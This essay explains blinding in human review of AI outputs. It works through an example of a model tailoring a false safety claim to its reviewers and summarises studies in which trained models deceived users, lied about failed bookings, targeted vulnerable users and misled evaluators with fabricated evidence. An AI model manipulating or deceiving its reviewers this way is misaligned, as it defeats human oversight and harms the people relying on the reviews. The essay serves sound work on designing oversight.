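# Blinding in the Review of AI Outputs: Hiding Reviewers from the Model, and the Model and the Stakes from Reviewers

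## What is hidden, and from whom, when people check an AI's work?

Blinding means withholding information from people who take part in a test or judgement when that information could distort what they do. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on reporting randomised clinical trials, Benjamin Franklin is usually credited with the first blinded experiment. He blindfolded people so that they could not know when he was applying mesmerism, a popular eighteenth-century healing technique, and showed that it was a sham. Drug trials later made the method routine. Orchestras now audition players behind a screen, and many journals remove authors' names from manuscripts before sending them out for review.

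The same idea applies when people check an AI system's work. Suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on customers' computers. A model writes a safety analysis of about twenty pages, arguing that the agent's safeguards are good enough. A coordinator picks three reviewers from the developer's reviewer pool of thirty people competent to judge such a document. Each returns a verdict of approve or reject, with a probability that the analysis is correct. A decision-maker, here the company's head of safety, reads the verdicts and either releases the agent or holds it back.

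Three pieces of information could spoil this arrangement. The first is who the reviewers are. If the model has this information, it could tailor its analysis to them by dwelling on the kind of evidence that one reviewer is known to trust and passing lightly over a weakness that none of the three has the background to notice. This could win their approval without making the analysis any more correct, and their approval would be weak evidence of what a fourth reader would have found.

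Reviewers could know the model's identity, meaning which system, version or developer produced the analysis. Their opinion of the model or its developer can then affect their verdict. A reviewer who has seen a model do well for months may skim its work, while one who distrusts the developer may hunt for faults he would forgive elsewhere.

Reviewers could also know the stakes, meaning what will happen as a result of their verdict and who it will affect. If they know that a rejection will stop a launch their colleagues have worked on for a year, they may apply a lower standard. If they are thinking about the damage a bad agent could do, they may reject a sound analysis to be safe. In both cases, the decision-maker asked whether the analysis is correct but received three opinions on whether to release the agent.

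None of this requires bad faith. Experiments would have to show how far each of these fears comes true. With all three blinds in place, the information in the example is divided as follows:

| | Who the reviewers are | Which model wrote the analysis | What hangs on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hidden | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| Reviewers | Each knows only about herself | Hidden | Hidden |
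| Coordinator | Knows | No need to know | No need to know |
| Decision-maker | May know | Knows | Knows |

Blinding keeps information from people whose task it could distort and leaves it with someone who needs it. The blinded parties don't have to be human. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) extends the idea to institutions and algorithms, and a coordinator can withhold the stakes and the name of the model being reviewed from an AI reviewer just as well as from a person.

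### The vocabulary of trials and journals

In medicine, blinding has a narrower meaning. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* defines it as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people in the trial whom it might influence, and rates it as especially important when the outcome is subjective. A verdict on a twenty-page argument is highly subjective. Unblinding happens when the blinded party learns or correctly infers the hidden information. For example, a patient who develops a known side effect of the drug can work out that she is not taking the placebo, and a reviewer may recognise a model by its phrasing.

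People often confuse blinding with allocation concealment, which comes earlier in a trial. Allocation concealment prevents the doctor who enrols patients from seeing the random list that fixes which treatment each will get. If she could see that the next place on the list was a placebo, she might hold back a very sick patient until a place with the drug came up, and the two groups would then differ before treatment began. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guidance on trial protocols, says concealment must last until assignment "irreversibly occurs". According to the CONSORT guidance, trialists can always conceal allocation, but they cannot always use blinding. A surgeon, for example, will know which operation she performed.

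*Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* counts concealment of the list of treatment assignments as adequate only if it also prevents informed guesses about upcoming assignments. Many trials randomise in blocks, say eight patients at a time with four going to each treatment. A doctor who knows the block size and has seen the first four patients get the drug knows that the next four will get the other treatment.

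Both ideas carry over to the safety analysis. Hiding the model's identity or the stakes from reviewers is blinding in roughly the sense used in trials. Hiding the reviewers from the model is closer to allocation concealment, because their names need to stay secret only until the model submits its final text. Revealing the names after that can't change the text, though it could affect the model's answers if the reviewers question it. A small pool of reviewers makes guessing easier, just as a small block does in a trial. If the coordinator picks a panel of three at random, each member of a pool of thirty has a one in ten chance of being chosen. In a pool of four the chance is three in four, so the model could simply write to suit all four. Concealment also guards against interference by people, since a product manager who could see which reviewers were next in line might hold the analysis back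 until the lenient ones came up.

The labels "single-blind" and "double-blind" are of limited help because their meanings vary by field. In medicine, single-blind usually means that patients do not know which treatment they are getting, and double-blind that the people treating them do not know either. In journal reviewing, single-blind means that the reviewers know who the author is but the author does not know who the reviewers are. Double-blind review hides each from the other. *No Peeking* (Ballantyne and Celniker, 2024), a philosophical defence of blind review, gives the journal *Ergo* as an example of triple-blind review, which also hides the author from the editor.

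Even in medicine, terms like "double-blind" have no settled meaning. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, cite a survey in which 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of groups that would be blinded in a double-blind trial; 25 textbooks gave nine. They count eleven groups that could be blinded, from patients to the people who write the manuscript, which makes 55 possible pairs. Of 83 published trials described as double-blind, 41 did not identify any blinded group. Lang and Stroup would drop the adjectives and have every trial report include a "Who Knew" table that lists each group, what information was withheld from it, how it was withheld, and whether the blinding succeeded.

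Journals have tried to standardize the terms instead. The National Information Standards Organization, an American standards body, published *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* in 2023, and Boston College's *Standards Established for Peer-Review Terminology* sets out its categories. "Single anonymized", for example, means that the author doesn't know who the reviewer is, the reviewer knows who the author is, and the editor knows both. These terms are clearer, but they cover only identities and include no term for hiding the stakes. For the review of AI outputs, it seems better to follow Lang and Stroup's recommendation to name the party and the information, as in "the coordinator hid the model identity from the reviewers", and to say afterwards whether the information stayed hidden.

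### Two practices that resemble blinding

Hiding reviewers' identities from a model is different from hiding that its work will be reviewed. *Comments on describing blinding*, a section of an online textbook on research methods, makes a similar distinction. People may be unaware that they are in a study, or they may know about the study but not which group they are in. Ethics rules often forbid keeping human participants unaware that they are in a study. With models, hiding the test can matter because a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use might behave well only in tests. Developers who worry about this try to make their tests look like ordinary use. In the running example, the model has information that people will judge its analysis, but it doesn't have their names or anything from which it could infer what they are like.

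Blinding also resembles an instruction to disregard something. Kornhauser's essay on deliberate ignorance starts from the dictionary sense of "to ignore", which is to disregard intentionally, and a person can do that only with something she knows. A coordinator who writes "please set aside the fact that our own model wrote this" tells three reviewers that their own company's model wrote it. American legal writing uses "blindfolding" the jury to mean both keeping facts from jurors and discouraging them from thinking about the consequences of their verdict. *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences*, a study of civil juries, concerns the courtroom equivalent of hiding the stakes from reviewers.

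Ballantyne and Celniker argue firmly for withholding irrelevant information from reviewers. They grant that many scientists have good motives, but say that good motives do not stop such information from biasing a judgement once the reviewer has it. Experiments on authors' prestige support this claim. Withholding is also easier to verify, because anyone can check whether the coordinator removed a name from a file, while not even the reviewer can check whether they succeeded in disregarding it.

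### When withholding a cue improves a judgement

A person can judge better by knowing less. The legal scholar Robert MacCoun gives the most general account of why in *Blinding to Remove Biases in Science and Society* (2020), which treats blinding as a form of deliberate ignorance. He restated the main points in the newsletter of the Brunswik Society (2021). MacCoun uses the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, which can be drawn as a column of cues, the things a judge can observe. Lines on the right connect each cue to the truth, and are thicker the better the cue predicts it. Lines on the left connect each cue to the judgement, and are thicker the more the cue sways the judge. Judgement goes wrong where a cue's two lines differ in thickness.

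He concludes that blinding is appropriate when judges give a cue too much weight, or use one that has no real connection with the truth. Blinding "may be unnecessary" when a cue is valid and judges use it properly, or when it is worthless and they already ignore it.

When a cue does predict quality, hiding it reduces a reviewer's error only if it sways her more than twice as much as it should, so some cues that reviewers overweight are still better left visible. Suppose reviewers score safety analyses out of 100, and a certain model's analyses really are 4 points better than a careful reading of the text would suggest. A reviewer who sees the model's name and adds 6 points is 2 points too high, but without the name she would be 4 points too low. If she adds 10 points, she is 6 points too high, and hiding the name helps. More generally, let *b* be what the cue truly predicts beyond everything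 else the reviewer can see, and *w* the weight she gives it. Her error from this source is *w* − *b* with the cue and *b* in size without it, so blinding reduces squared error when (*w* − *b*)² > *b*², which for positive *b* and *w* means *w* > 2*b*.

When the reviewer gives the cue a weight between *b* and 2*b*, she overrates it but still does better with it than without it. MacCoun also suggests training the judge or replacing her with a statistical formula, and those remedies fit this case better than hiding the cue. Hiding the cue can only help if it predicts nothing, because any weight is then too much, or if reviewers read it the wrong way round. A larger panel is no substitute for hiding the cue, because if three reviewers each add 10 points for the same name, their average also rises by 10 points.

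The calculation assumes that the reviewer treats everything else the same way once the cue is gone. MacCoun gives a counterexample. Many American jurisdictions, hoping to reduce racial bias in hiring, barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Research he cites found that employers then hired fewer people from the groups they associated with crime, apparently because they used race as a proxy for the missing answer. A reviewer who isn't told the model's name may likewise guess it from the prose style and rely on that guess, which is less reliable than the name itself. MacCoun also points out that a cue can improve accuracy but reduce fairness. A body that reviews safety analyses from several companies might hide the companies' names even if they predicted quality, because each analysis deserves to be judged on its own merits.

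Knowing a model's name could help a reviewer judge its output if the model has a track record. Ballantyne and Celniker consider the parallel case of a scientist 95% of whose past papers are good, and a reviewer who is much less reliable at telling good papers from bad. The reviewer would do better to trust the record than her own blind reading. Ballantyne and Celniker accept this in principle but deny that it helps in practice, because topics and teams change, reputations outlast the work that earned them, and the public record leaves out the papers that failed. These objections look weaker for a model, because a developer can keep every output of a fixed version, including failures, and measure how often its analyses held up. But a new version starts with hardly any record, and reviewers are likely to carry the old version's reputation over to it.

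Still, a good record is a reason for somebody to use it, and that need not be the reviewers. The decision-maker can combine three blind verdicts with the model's measured record and count the record once, at a weight she has chosen openly. This fits the view of Ballantyne and Celniker that relevance depends on the task. The stakes are an even clearer case. An analysis is no more or less correct because a release hangs on it, so for the question put to the reviewers *b* is close to zero, while for the decision to release the stakes are indispensable. (They may also tell a reviewer how hard to look, which is a real cost of hiding them.)

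The reviewers' identity fits the lens model less neatly, because it is information for the writer to use and not a cue to the quality of the analysis. Reviewers can normally learn something from cues such as a clear structure, an admission of weak points and a reference to the right earlier incidents, because careful analyses have them more often than careless ones. But a model that knows its three reviewers can supply whichever of these cues they trust, whether or not the analysis was careful, and the cues then predict quality less well than the reviewers think.

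## What does a model gain from knowing who will judge it?

A model that knows its reviewer can pick the text most likely to persuade her, rather than a single text for every reviewer it might face. The gain from knowing is how much this improves its chance of persuading her.

Let *a*(*y*, *r*) be the chance that reviewer *r* approves output *y*. Assume for now that the model wants approval and nothing else, and that it can predict these chances perfectly. When it knows the reviewer, it can find the best output for each one, so its success rate is

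> average over *r* of [ max over *y* of *a*(*y*, *r*) ]

When it is blind, it has to settle on one output for all of them, and the best it can do is

> max over *y* of [ average over *r* of *a*(*y*, *r*) ]

The informed model's overall chance of approval is never lower than the blind model's, because the informed model could send every reviewer the same text the blind model would choose. If some reviewer is more likely to approve a different text, the informed model can send her that one and do better. Decision theorists call the difference between the two chances the expected value of perfect information.

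Blinding can remove only that gap. The gap is zero if one text works best on every reviewer, and it grows as reviewers' tastes diverge. Hiding who the reviewers are does not reduce the second quantity, the approval a model can win from reviewers it cannot identify. Neither the first quantity nor the second depends on whether the output is correct.

### A false claim before a panel of three

Suppose the safety analysis falsely claims that the coding agent can never delete a customer's files without asking. The model can argue for this claim in two styles. Style A is dense and technical, and 60% of specialists but only 20% of generalists approve it. Style B is a plain narrative, and 20% of specialists and 60% of generalists approve it. Each of the three reviewers is equally likely to be a specialist or a generalist, and the majority decides.

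A blind model gains nothing by choosing one style over the other. With either style, each reviewer approves with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the probability of at least two approvals out of three is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

In the next case, the model sees the panel but must send the same text to all three reviewers. A quarter of the time, the reviewers are all of one type. Each then approves a text in the matching style with probability 0.6, so the claim passes with probability 0.648. Otherwise the panel splits two to one, and the model writes for the pair. Both members of the pair approve with probability 0.36. The claim also passes if exactly one of them approves (0.48) and the third reviewer does too (0.2), which adds 0.096 for a total of 0.456. The average over all panels is 0.504.

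If the model can send each reviewer a version in the style that suits her, the claim passes 64.8% of the time, regardless of who is on the panel.

The last column of the table adds style C, perhaps a confident tone with invented statistics, which persuades 50% of specialists and 50% of generalists.

| What the model knows | Chance the false claim passes, styles A and B | Same, with style C added |
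|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the panel | 35.2% | 50.0% |
| The panel, but one text for all | 50.4% | 53.7% |
| The panel, and a separate text for each reviewer | 64.8% | 64.8% |

When style C is available, hiding the panel cuts the false claim's chances by at most 14.8 points, compared with 29.6 without C. Blinding helps less because the blind model now has a style that works on every reviewer. On split panels, even the informed model does better with C, which gives the false claim a 50% chance instead of 45.6%.

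A coordinator who can't keep the reviewers' names secret can still require a single text for the whole panel, which removes about half of the model's advantage in the first case and three quarters in the second (middle row).

Blinding also makes less difference when the reviewers are similar. If 90% of the pool are specialists, a blinded model writes in style A and wins over a randomly chosen reviewer 56% of the time, compared with 60% if it knows the reviewer's type.

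Concealment doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a model guesses a single reviewer's type correctly three times in four. If it writes for the type it guesses, its chance of winning her approval is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, halfway between the 40% it would get blind and the 60% it would get if it knew her type. If style C is available, a guess that good gains the model nothing, because C already wins approval half the time without guessing.

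The decision-maker cares how much an approval should raise her confidence that an analysis is sound. Suppose half of all analyses are sound, and a sound one convinces any reviewer 80% of the time regardless of style, so it passes the panel 89.6% of the time. With only styles A and B available, an approved analysis has a 72% chance of being sound if the model was blind, 64% if it knew the panel but sent every reviewer the same text, and 58% if it tailored a text to each reviewer. The last figure is only 8 percentage points above the 50% she started with.

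These figures are for an idealised model. A real model can predict only roughly what each reviewer will approve, so it gains less from knowing a reviewer's name than the formula allows. It may also not seek approval at all, depending largely on how its developer trained it.

### Training a model to please people it can tell apart

Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings by paid annotators, and some have an interest in using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that ordinary users give for free. Unlike with annotators, the model often knows something about users, from what they write or from its notes on earlier conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns to do with that knowledge. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was small even for 2024, so the experiment is best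 read as a historical demonstration of what such training can produce.

No real users took part. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second. They then collected fresh conversations with the retrained chatbot and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. There were four environments:

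- In *therapy-talk*, a user describes a temptation such as gambling or drinking, and rates the chatbot highly if it encourages him.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- In *action-advice*, a user is wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If he does it he has a good experience, and his later ratings go up.
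- In *political-questions*, the user's question gives away his opinion, and he likes to hear agreement.

The chatbot started with ordinary safety training and behaved properly, apart from some lapses in action-advice. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four environments. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It advised a pharmacist with a gambling habit on how to take medication from her pharmacy unnoticed. Larger Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became markedly worse after the same training.

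In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic for therapy. So the researchers split the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement of their bad habits, and their profiles hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sensible advice, and their profiles hinted at independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their bad habits, while it still gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

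This result shows that, because the formula uses averages, a gap that looks negligible across a whole pool can mean that the model has learned to exploit one or two people in it. A blind chatbot would have no reason to encourage the gamblers, because encouragement would please two users in a hundred and put off the rest. Knowing which users are gamblers raises its average approval by at most two percentage points, since it changes the outcome for only 2% of users, but all of the harm falls on those users.

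The chatbot could also use an arbitrary cue to pick its targets. In a follow-up where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues removed the hints about character and made favourite colour the only difference between the groups, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target the gullible users. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful. If "Reviewer 7" is the same person in every round of training, that label could identify her to the model as well as her name would, even if the model never learns that she is a statistician. A coordinator who replaces names with labels would therefore have to change the labels from one review to the next.

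When the researchers removed even the colour, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which kind it was talking to. It made more mistakes, but it still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity mostly failed to detect this behaviour in the trained models. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse than before training, and those trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model. This is probably because a benchmark sends every model the same general-purpose questions, which don't contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. Someone who has the training prompts can check how the model treats each kind of user, but an outside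 tester usually can't.

Attempts to fix the harmful behaviour also partly failed. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the behaviour in therapy-talk but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a separate AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in booking-assistance the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

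The researchers built their environments to show that targeting can emerge, not to estimate how often it does, so someone running a review panel can't use the results to judge how common it is. They also concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do terrible things came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This fits their account, but many other things about those platforms could explain the cases.

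They think that paid annotators are harder to game than users because the model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can't exploit one person's quirks, so it can only use what works on average across all annotators. The second expression in the formula describes this case. Their main exception is the annotator who rates a model while conversing with it, as in some of Anthropic's early training work, because her messages reveal information about her. For the coordinator in the running example, this is an argument for blinding, but the experiment didn't test it because it had no annotators. The argument also leaves open how much a model can gain from what works on average.

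### Winning over strangers

A model can gain a lot from knowing who will judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn people's approval without giving the models information about any individual, then measured how well real people could judge the models' outputs. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the standard method of training a model on human ratings or on an automatic imitation of them.

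The researchers used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The reviewers were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups were blinded to whether an output came from the model before or after training.

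Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The measure that matters most here is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right:

| What the model was trained to satisfy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Imitation of users' preferences on a public chatbot-comparison site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
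| The two simplest tests of each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models achieved these increases of 18 to 24 points without knowing any reviewer's name, profile or favourite colour. They found what the worked example calls a style C. The question-answering model became better at inventing evidence that sounded relevant, and it stopped contradicting itself while arguing for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so people relied on a few quick tests, which the faulty programs passed.

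The tactics worked on most of the evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of them after the three kinds of training respectively. The programmers made more errors even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. By contrast, when Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, and hiding the reviewers from the model doesn't fix the reward.

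The model in the programming task had no information about any individual evaluator, but its reward reflected their habits as a group. The researchers observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). A model could also pick up the habits of the developer's pool of thirty reviewers. If their past verdicts go into training, the next model will have learned what they tend to check and skip, and it can use this without knowing which three are on the panel. To prevent that, the developer would have to keep the verdicts out of training, or have important outputs judged by people whose verdicts were never included.

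The two experiments can't be compared to find out which kind of knowledge helps a model more, because one measured harmful advice to simulated users and the other measured the mistakes of real readers and programmers. Neither measures the gap in the formula. That would require giving a model information about some of its judges but not others and comparing its success with each group, as experiments on personalised persuasion do. Together, though, the two experiments make it hard to believe that blinding alone is enough. The models in the second study had, in effect, no information about the individuals judging them, and people still accepted roughly half to two thirds or more of their wrong outputs.

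These models were small, and their judges worked under tight time limits. A panel that spends a day on a twenty-page analysis should do better, though it may not if the model is stronger.

### What people do when they know their audience

Psychologists had asked a similar question about people decades earlier. They use the term "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay confidential. Others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with a stranger, whom the experimenters described as liberal, described as conservative or did not describe.

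People who knew the stranger's politics shifted their answers towards that person's views. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more liberal, they averaged 5.49 when they expected to talk to a liberal and 4.37 when they expected a conservative, compared with 4.80 among people who expected no conversation. They did this even though they had little to gain, since they would never see the stranger again.

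People who didn't know the stranger's views had no position to shift towards, and they thought harder. The experimenters had everyone write down their thoughts and scored these for complexity, again from 1 to 7, giving more points for seeing several sides of an issue and connecting them. The average was 2.05 for people facing an unknown audience, 1.56 for those facing none, 1.66 for those facing a known liberal and 1.76 for those facing a known conservative. People who can't tell which objection is coming have to prepare for all of them, which Tetlock and colleagues call pre-emptive self-criticism.

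Both effects appeared only when people wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. Those who stated their opinion first didn't shift significantly towards any audience's view. Among them, people who expected to defend themselves wrote simpler thoughts than those who didn't, whoever the audience was, apparently because they were collecting reasons why they had been right.

The differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and complex thinking isn't necessarily accurate. Earlier experiments by Tetlock did find that people who expected to justify themselves were less influenced by first impressions and less overconfident. But the wider literature is mixed. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review drew the same distinction between known and unknown audiences. Hall (2015) cites the review as finding that accountability can strengthen biases as well as weaken them, and the National Academies'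 *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) cites it in warning American intelligence agencies that accountability "is no panacea".

*Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, found that accountability could also lead working professionals to stress information their key constituencies would find acceptable over the most accurate information. It found that effects in this setting differed considerably from those in the laboratory. For more evidence on how far the laboratory results generalize, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published up to 2016.

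The argument that blinding makes people think more carefully carries over only partly to models. In the worked example, a blind model would do best with a text that meets the objections of both specialists and generalists, which should be easier with a sound analysis than an unsound one. If so, blinding would not only close the gap in the formula but also push the model towards the kind of text that only good work can support. But the models that Wen and colleagues trained also faced unknown judges, and they got better at fabrication. The effect in people may also come partly from not wanting to look foolish (it was stronger in those with more social anxiety), and there's no obvious reason to expect that from a model.

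The finding about taking a position first may be more useful. In the running example, the developer's model has to write an analysis arguing that the safeguards are good enough, so its conclusion is fixed before it begins. People who had already taken a position became more one-sided when they expected to defend themselves, even to an audience whose views they didn't know. If models resemble people in this respect, the developer should hide the reviewers and also ask the model whether the safeguards are good enough, instead of telling it to argue that they are.

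## How much does knowing the audience add to an AI's persuasiveness?

Researchers who study political persuasion and chatbot advice have often tested how much more a model influences people when it has information about them, which they call personalisation. Most found small gains or none. But their participants were forming opinions or making choices, which is different from looking for mistakes in a safety analysis.

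### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

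The researchers supplied personal data in three ways:

- In the prompt, they gave the model the participant's starting rating and the explanation he had written for it.
- In fine-tuning (further training on examples), they used about 9,000 earlier conversations that had changed people's minds. Roughly half included the rating and explanation plus nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how much the issue mattered to the person.
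- They also trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will move someone. At each turn it picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies, and in a random half of conversations it had all the same personal data to go on.

The reward model comes closest to the formula for the gain from knowing the reviewer, because it searches for the most persuasive reply with or without information about the recipient. However, it chose from only a few candidates, all generated from the same prompt.

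Averaged over the three methods, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. Other changes usually did more:

| What the researchers changed | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the model personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Added a reward model to open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
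| Added a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Told the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Used the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |

On commercial models, the reward model did little better than personal data, so the evidence that other methods matter more than personal data has to come from the remaining rows. The instruction to use facts is probably the most relevant to a written safety analysis. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points for each checkable claim a model made, and at that rate, personal data added as much as one or two extra claims. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

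Two strategies that adapt to the listener did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. One was moral reframing, which connects the position to the audience's moral values. The other was deep canvassing, which draws out a person's views before arguing with them.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that personalisation can help only if people respond differently to the same message, and they take the small effect they found as a sign that responses don't differ much. In the three-person panel example, a dense stream of facts would be an example of style C, which a model can use without knowing anything about its readers.

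A shift of 0.43 percentage points would rarely change a reviewer's verdict. Suppose reviewers' estimates of the probability that an analysis is correct are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and reviewers approve anything above 80%. Raising every estimate by 0.43 points would switch fewer than 1 reviewer in 100 from rejecting to approving. Raising them by 8.5 points, the effect of the conversation without any personal data, would switch 17 in 100.

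Even with this average, personal data could work very well on a few people, like the 2% of simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. If it had worked on only 2% of the British participants, it would have had to move each of them by about 21 points to produce the same average. An effect that large would matter a great deal if one of them sat on a panel of three.

### When a tailored message does no better

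In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's own positions on immigration (1,862 Americans) and on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 Americans). Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their personal traits and beliefs. Both kinds of message shifted attitudes by a few percentage points compared with a control group, and the tailored one was not clearly more persuasive.

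This doesn't contradict the British result. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43.

GPT-4 used its knowledge of the audience mostly to change the wording of its messages, while the arguments stayed much the same. When the researchers had a model summarise the core argument of each message in a sentence, the summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. This helps separate the effect of tailoring from the quality of the argument, but a model trying to get a false claim past a particular reviewer might well change the argument itself.

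Tailoring did no better in a field test with real advertisements. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, had three models, all now old, write advertisements for four demographic groups, then ran the advertisements on Meta's platforms. The models adapted the tone, introduced themes relevant to the group, or emphasised different parts of the source material. None of these strategies significantly raised engagement compared with untailored advertisements, and some lowered it for some groups. A demographic group is a much cruder target than a named reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of what a model could do with one person's file.

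Tailoring can even backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. For half of the participants, it explained the arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. Its tone was varied separately between neutral and warm, and the warm version used greetings, praise and emojis.

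The neutral assistant with no analogies lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either analogies or warmth alone made it about 7 points less effective on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as effective as the neutral one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments or revealed an intention to persuade, but they tested neither explanation. The tailored answers were also longer and easier to read, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the separate effects of analogies and warmth were no longer significant.

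None of these differences appeared in people's decisions. With each of the four versions of the assistant, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. A model with no information about its readers could therefore overturn most of their initial approvals.

The assistant made its tailoring obvious with phrases like "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by the person's field. A reviewer would get no such warning from a model that left out the topic she understands best. Experiments with visible tailoring may therefore underestimate the effect hidden tailoring could have.

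People may also get used to personalisation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had a summary of a long survey the person had filled in, summaries of their earlier conversations, or no personal information. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were about 0.4 standard deviations less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people in the third group. Willingness then rose in every group, and the survey group largely caught up.

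The chatbot's manner may have put people off on the first day, since the drop can't have come entirely from what it knew about them. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, only an instruction to personalise, and people reacted to it almost as badly as to the one with their survey answers.

### Where knowing the person seems to help more

People often cite two older studies as evidence for larger gains. In one, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, people found these messages more persuasive than untailored ones and were willing to pay or donate more. Willingness to pay is better evidence than ratings of persuasiveness, which are weak evidence on their own. El Fraihi and colleagues found that people's opinions of an advertisement could differ from what they did when they saw it.

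In the other study, by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 debated people online. When it had a profile of its opponent, it changed minds more often than human debaters did. This comparison alone can't show how much the profile contributed, because GPT-4 differs from a human debater in many other ways. According to Yazan and colleagues, the personalised arguments worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on strong ones.

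Yazan and colleagues also describe how an apparent gain from personalisation can disappear once researchers add an unpersonalised comparison. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion in which every participant talked to a personalised chatbot, and personalisation came out as the most effective strategy in an analysis after the fact. They then ran a fourth experiment with both kinds of chatbot and found no significant difference between them.

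*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of a larger gain. In the study, 240 American investors ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their age, occupation, income, household, location and values. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their changes tended to be towards the model's ranking. Matching the model's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

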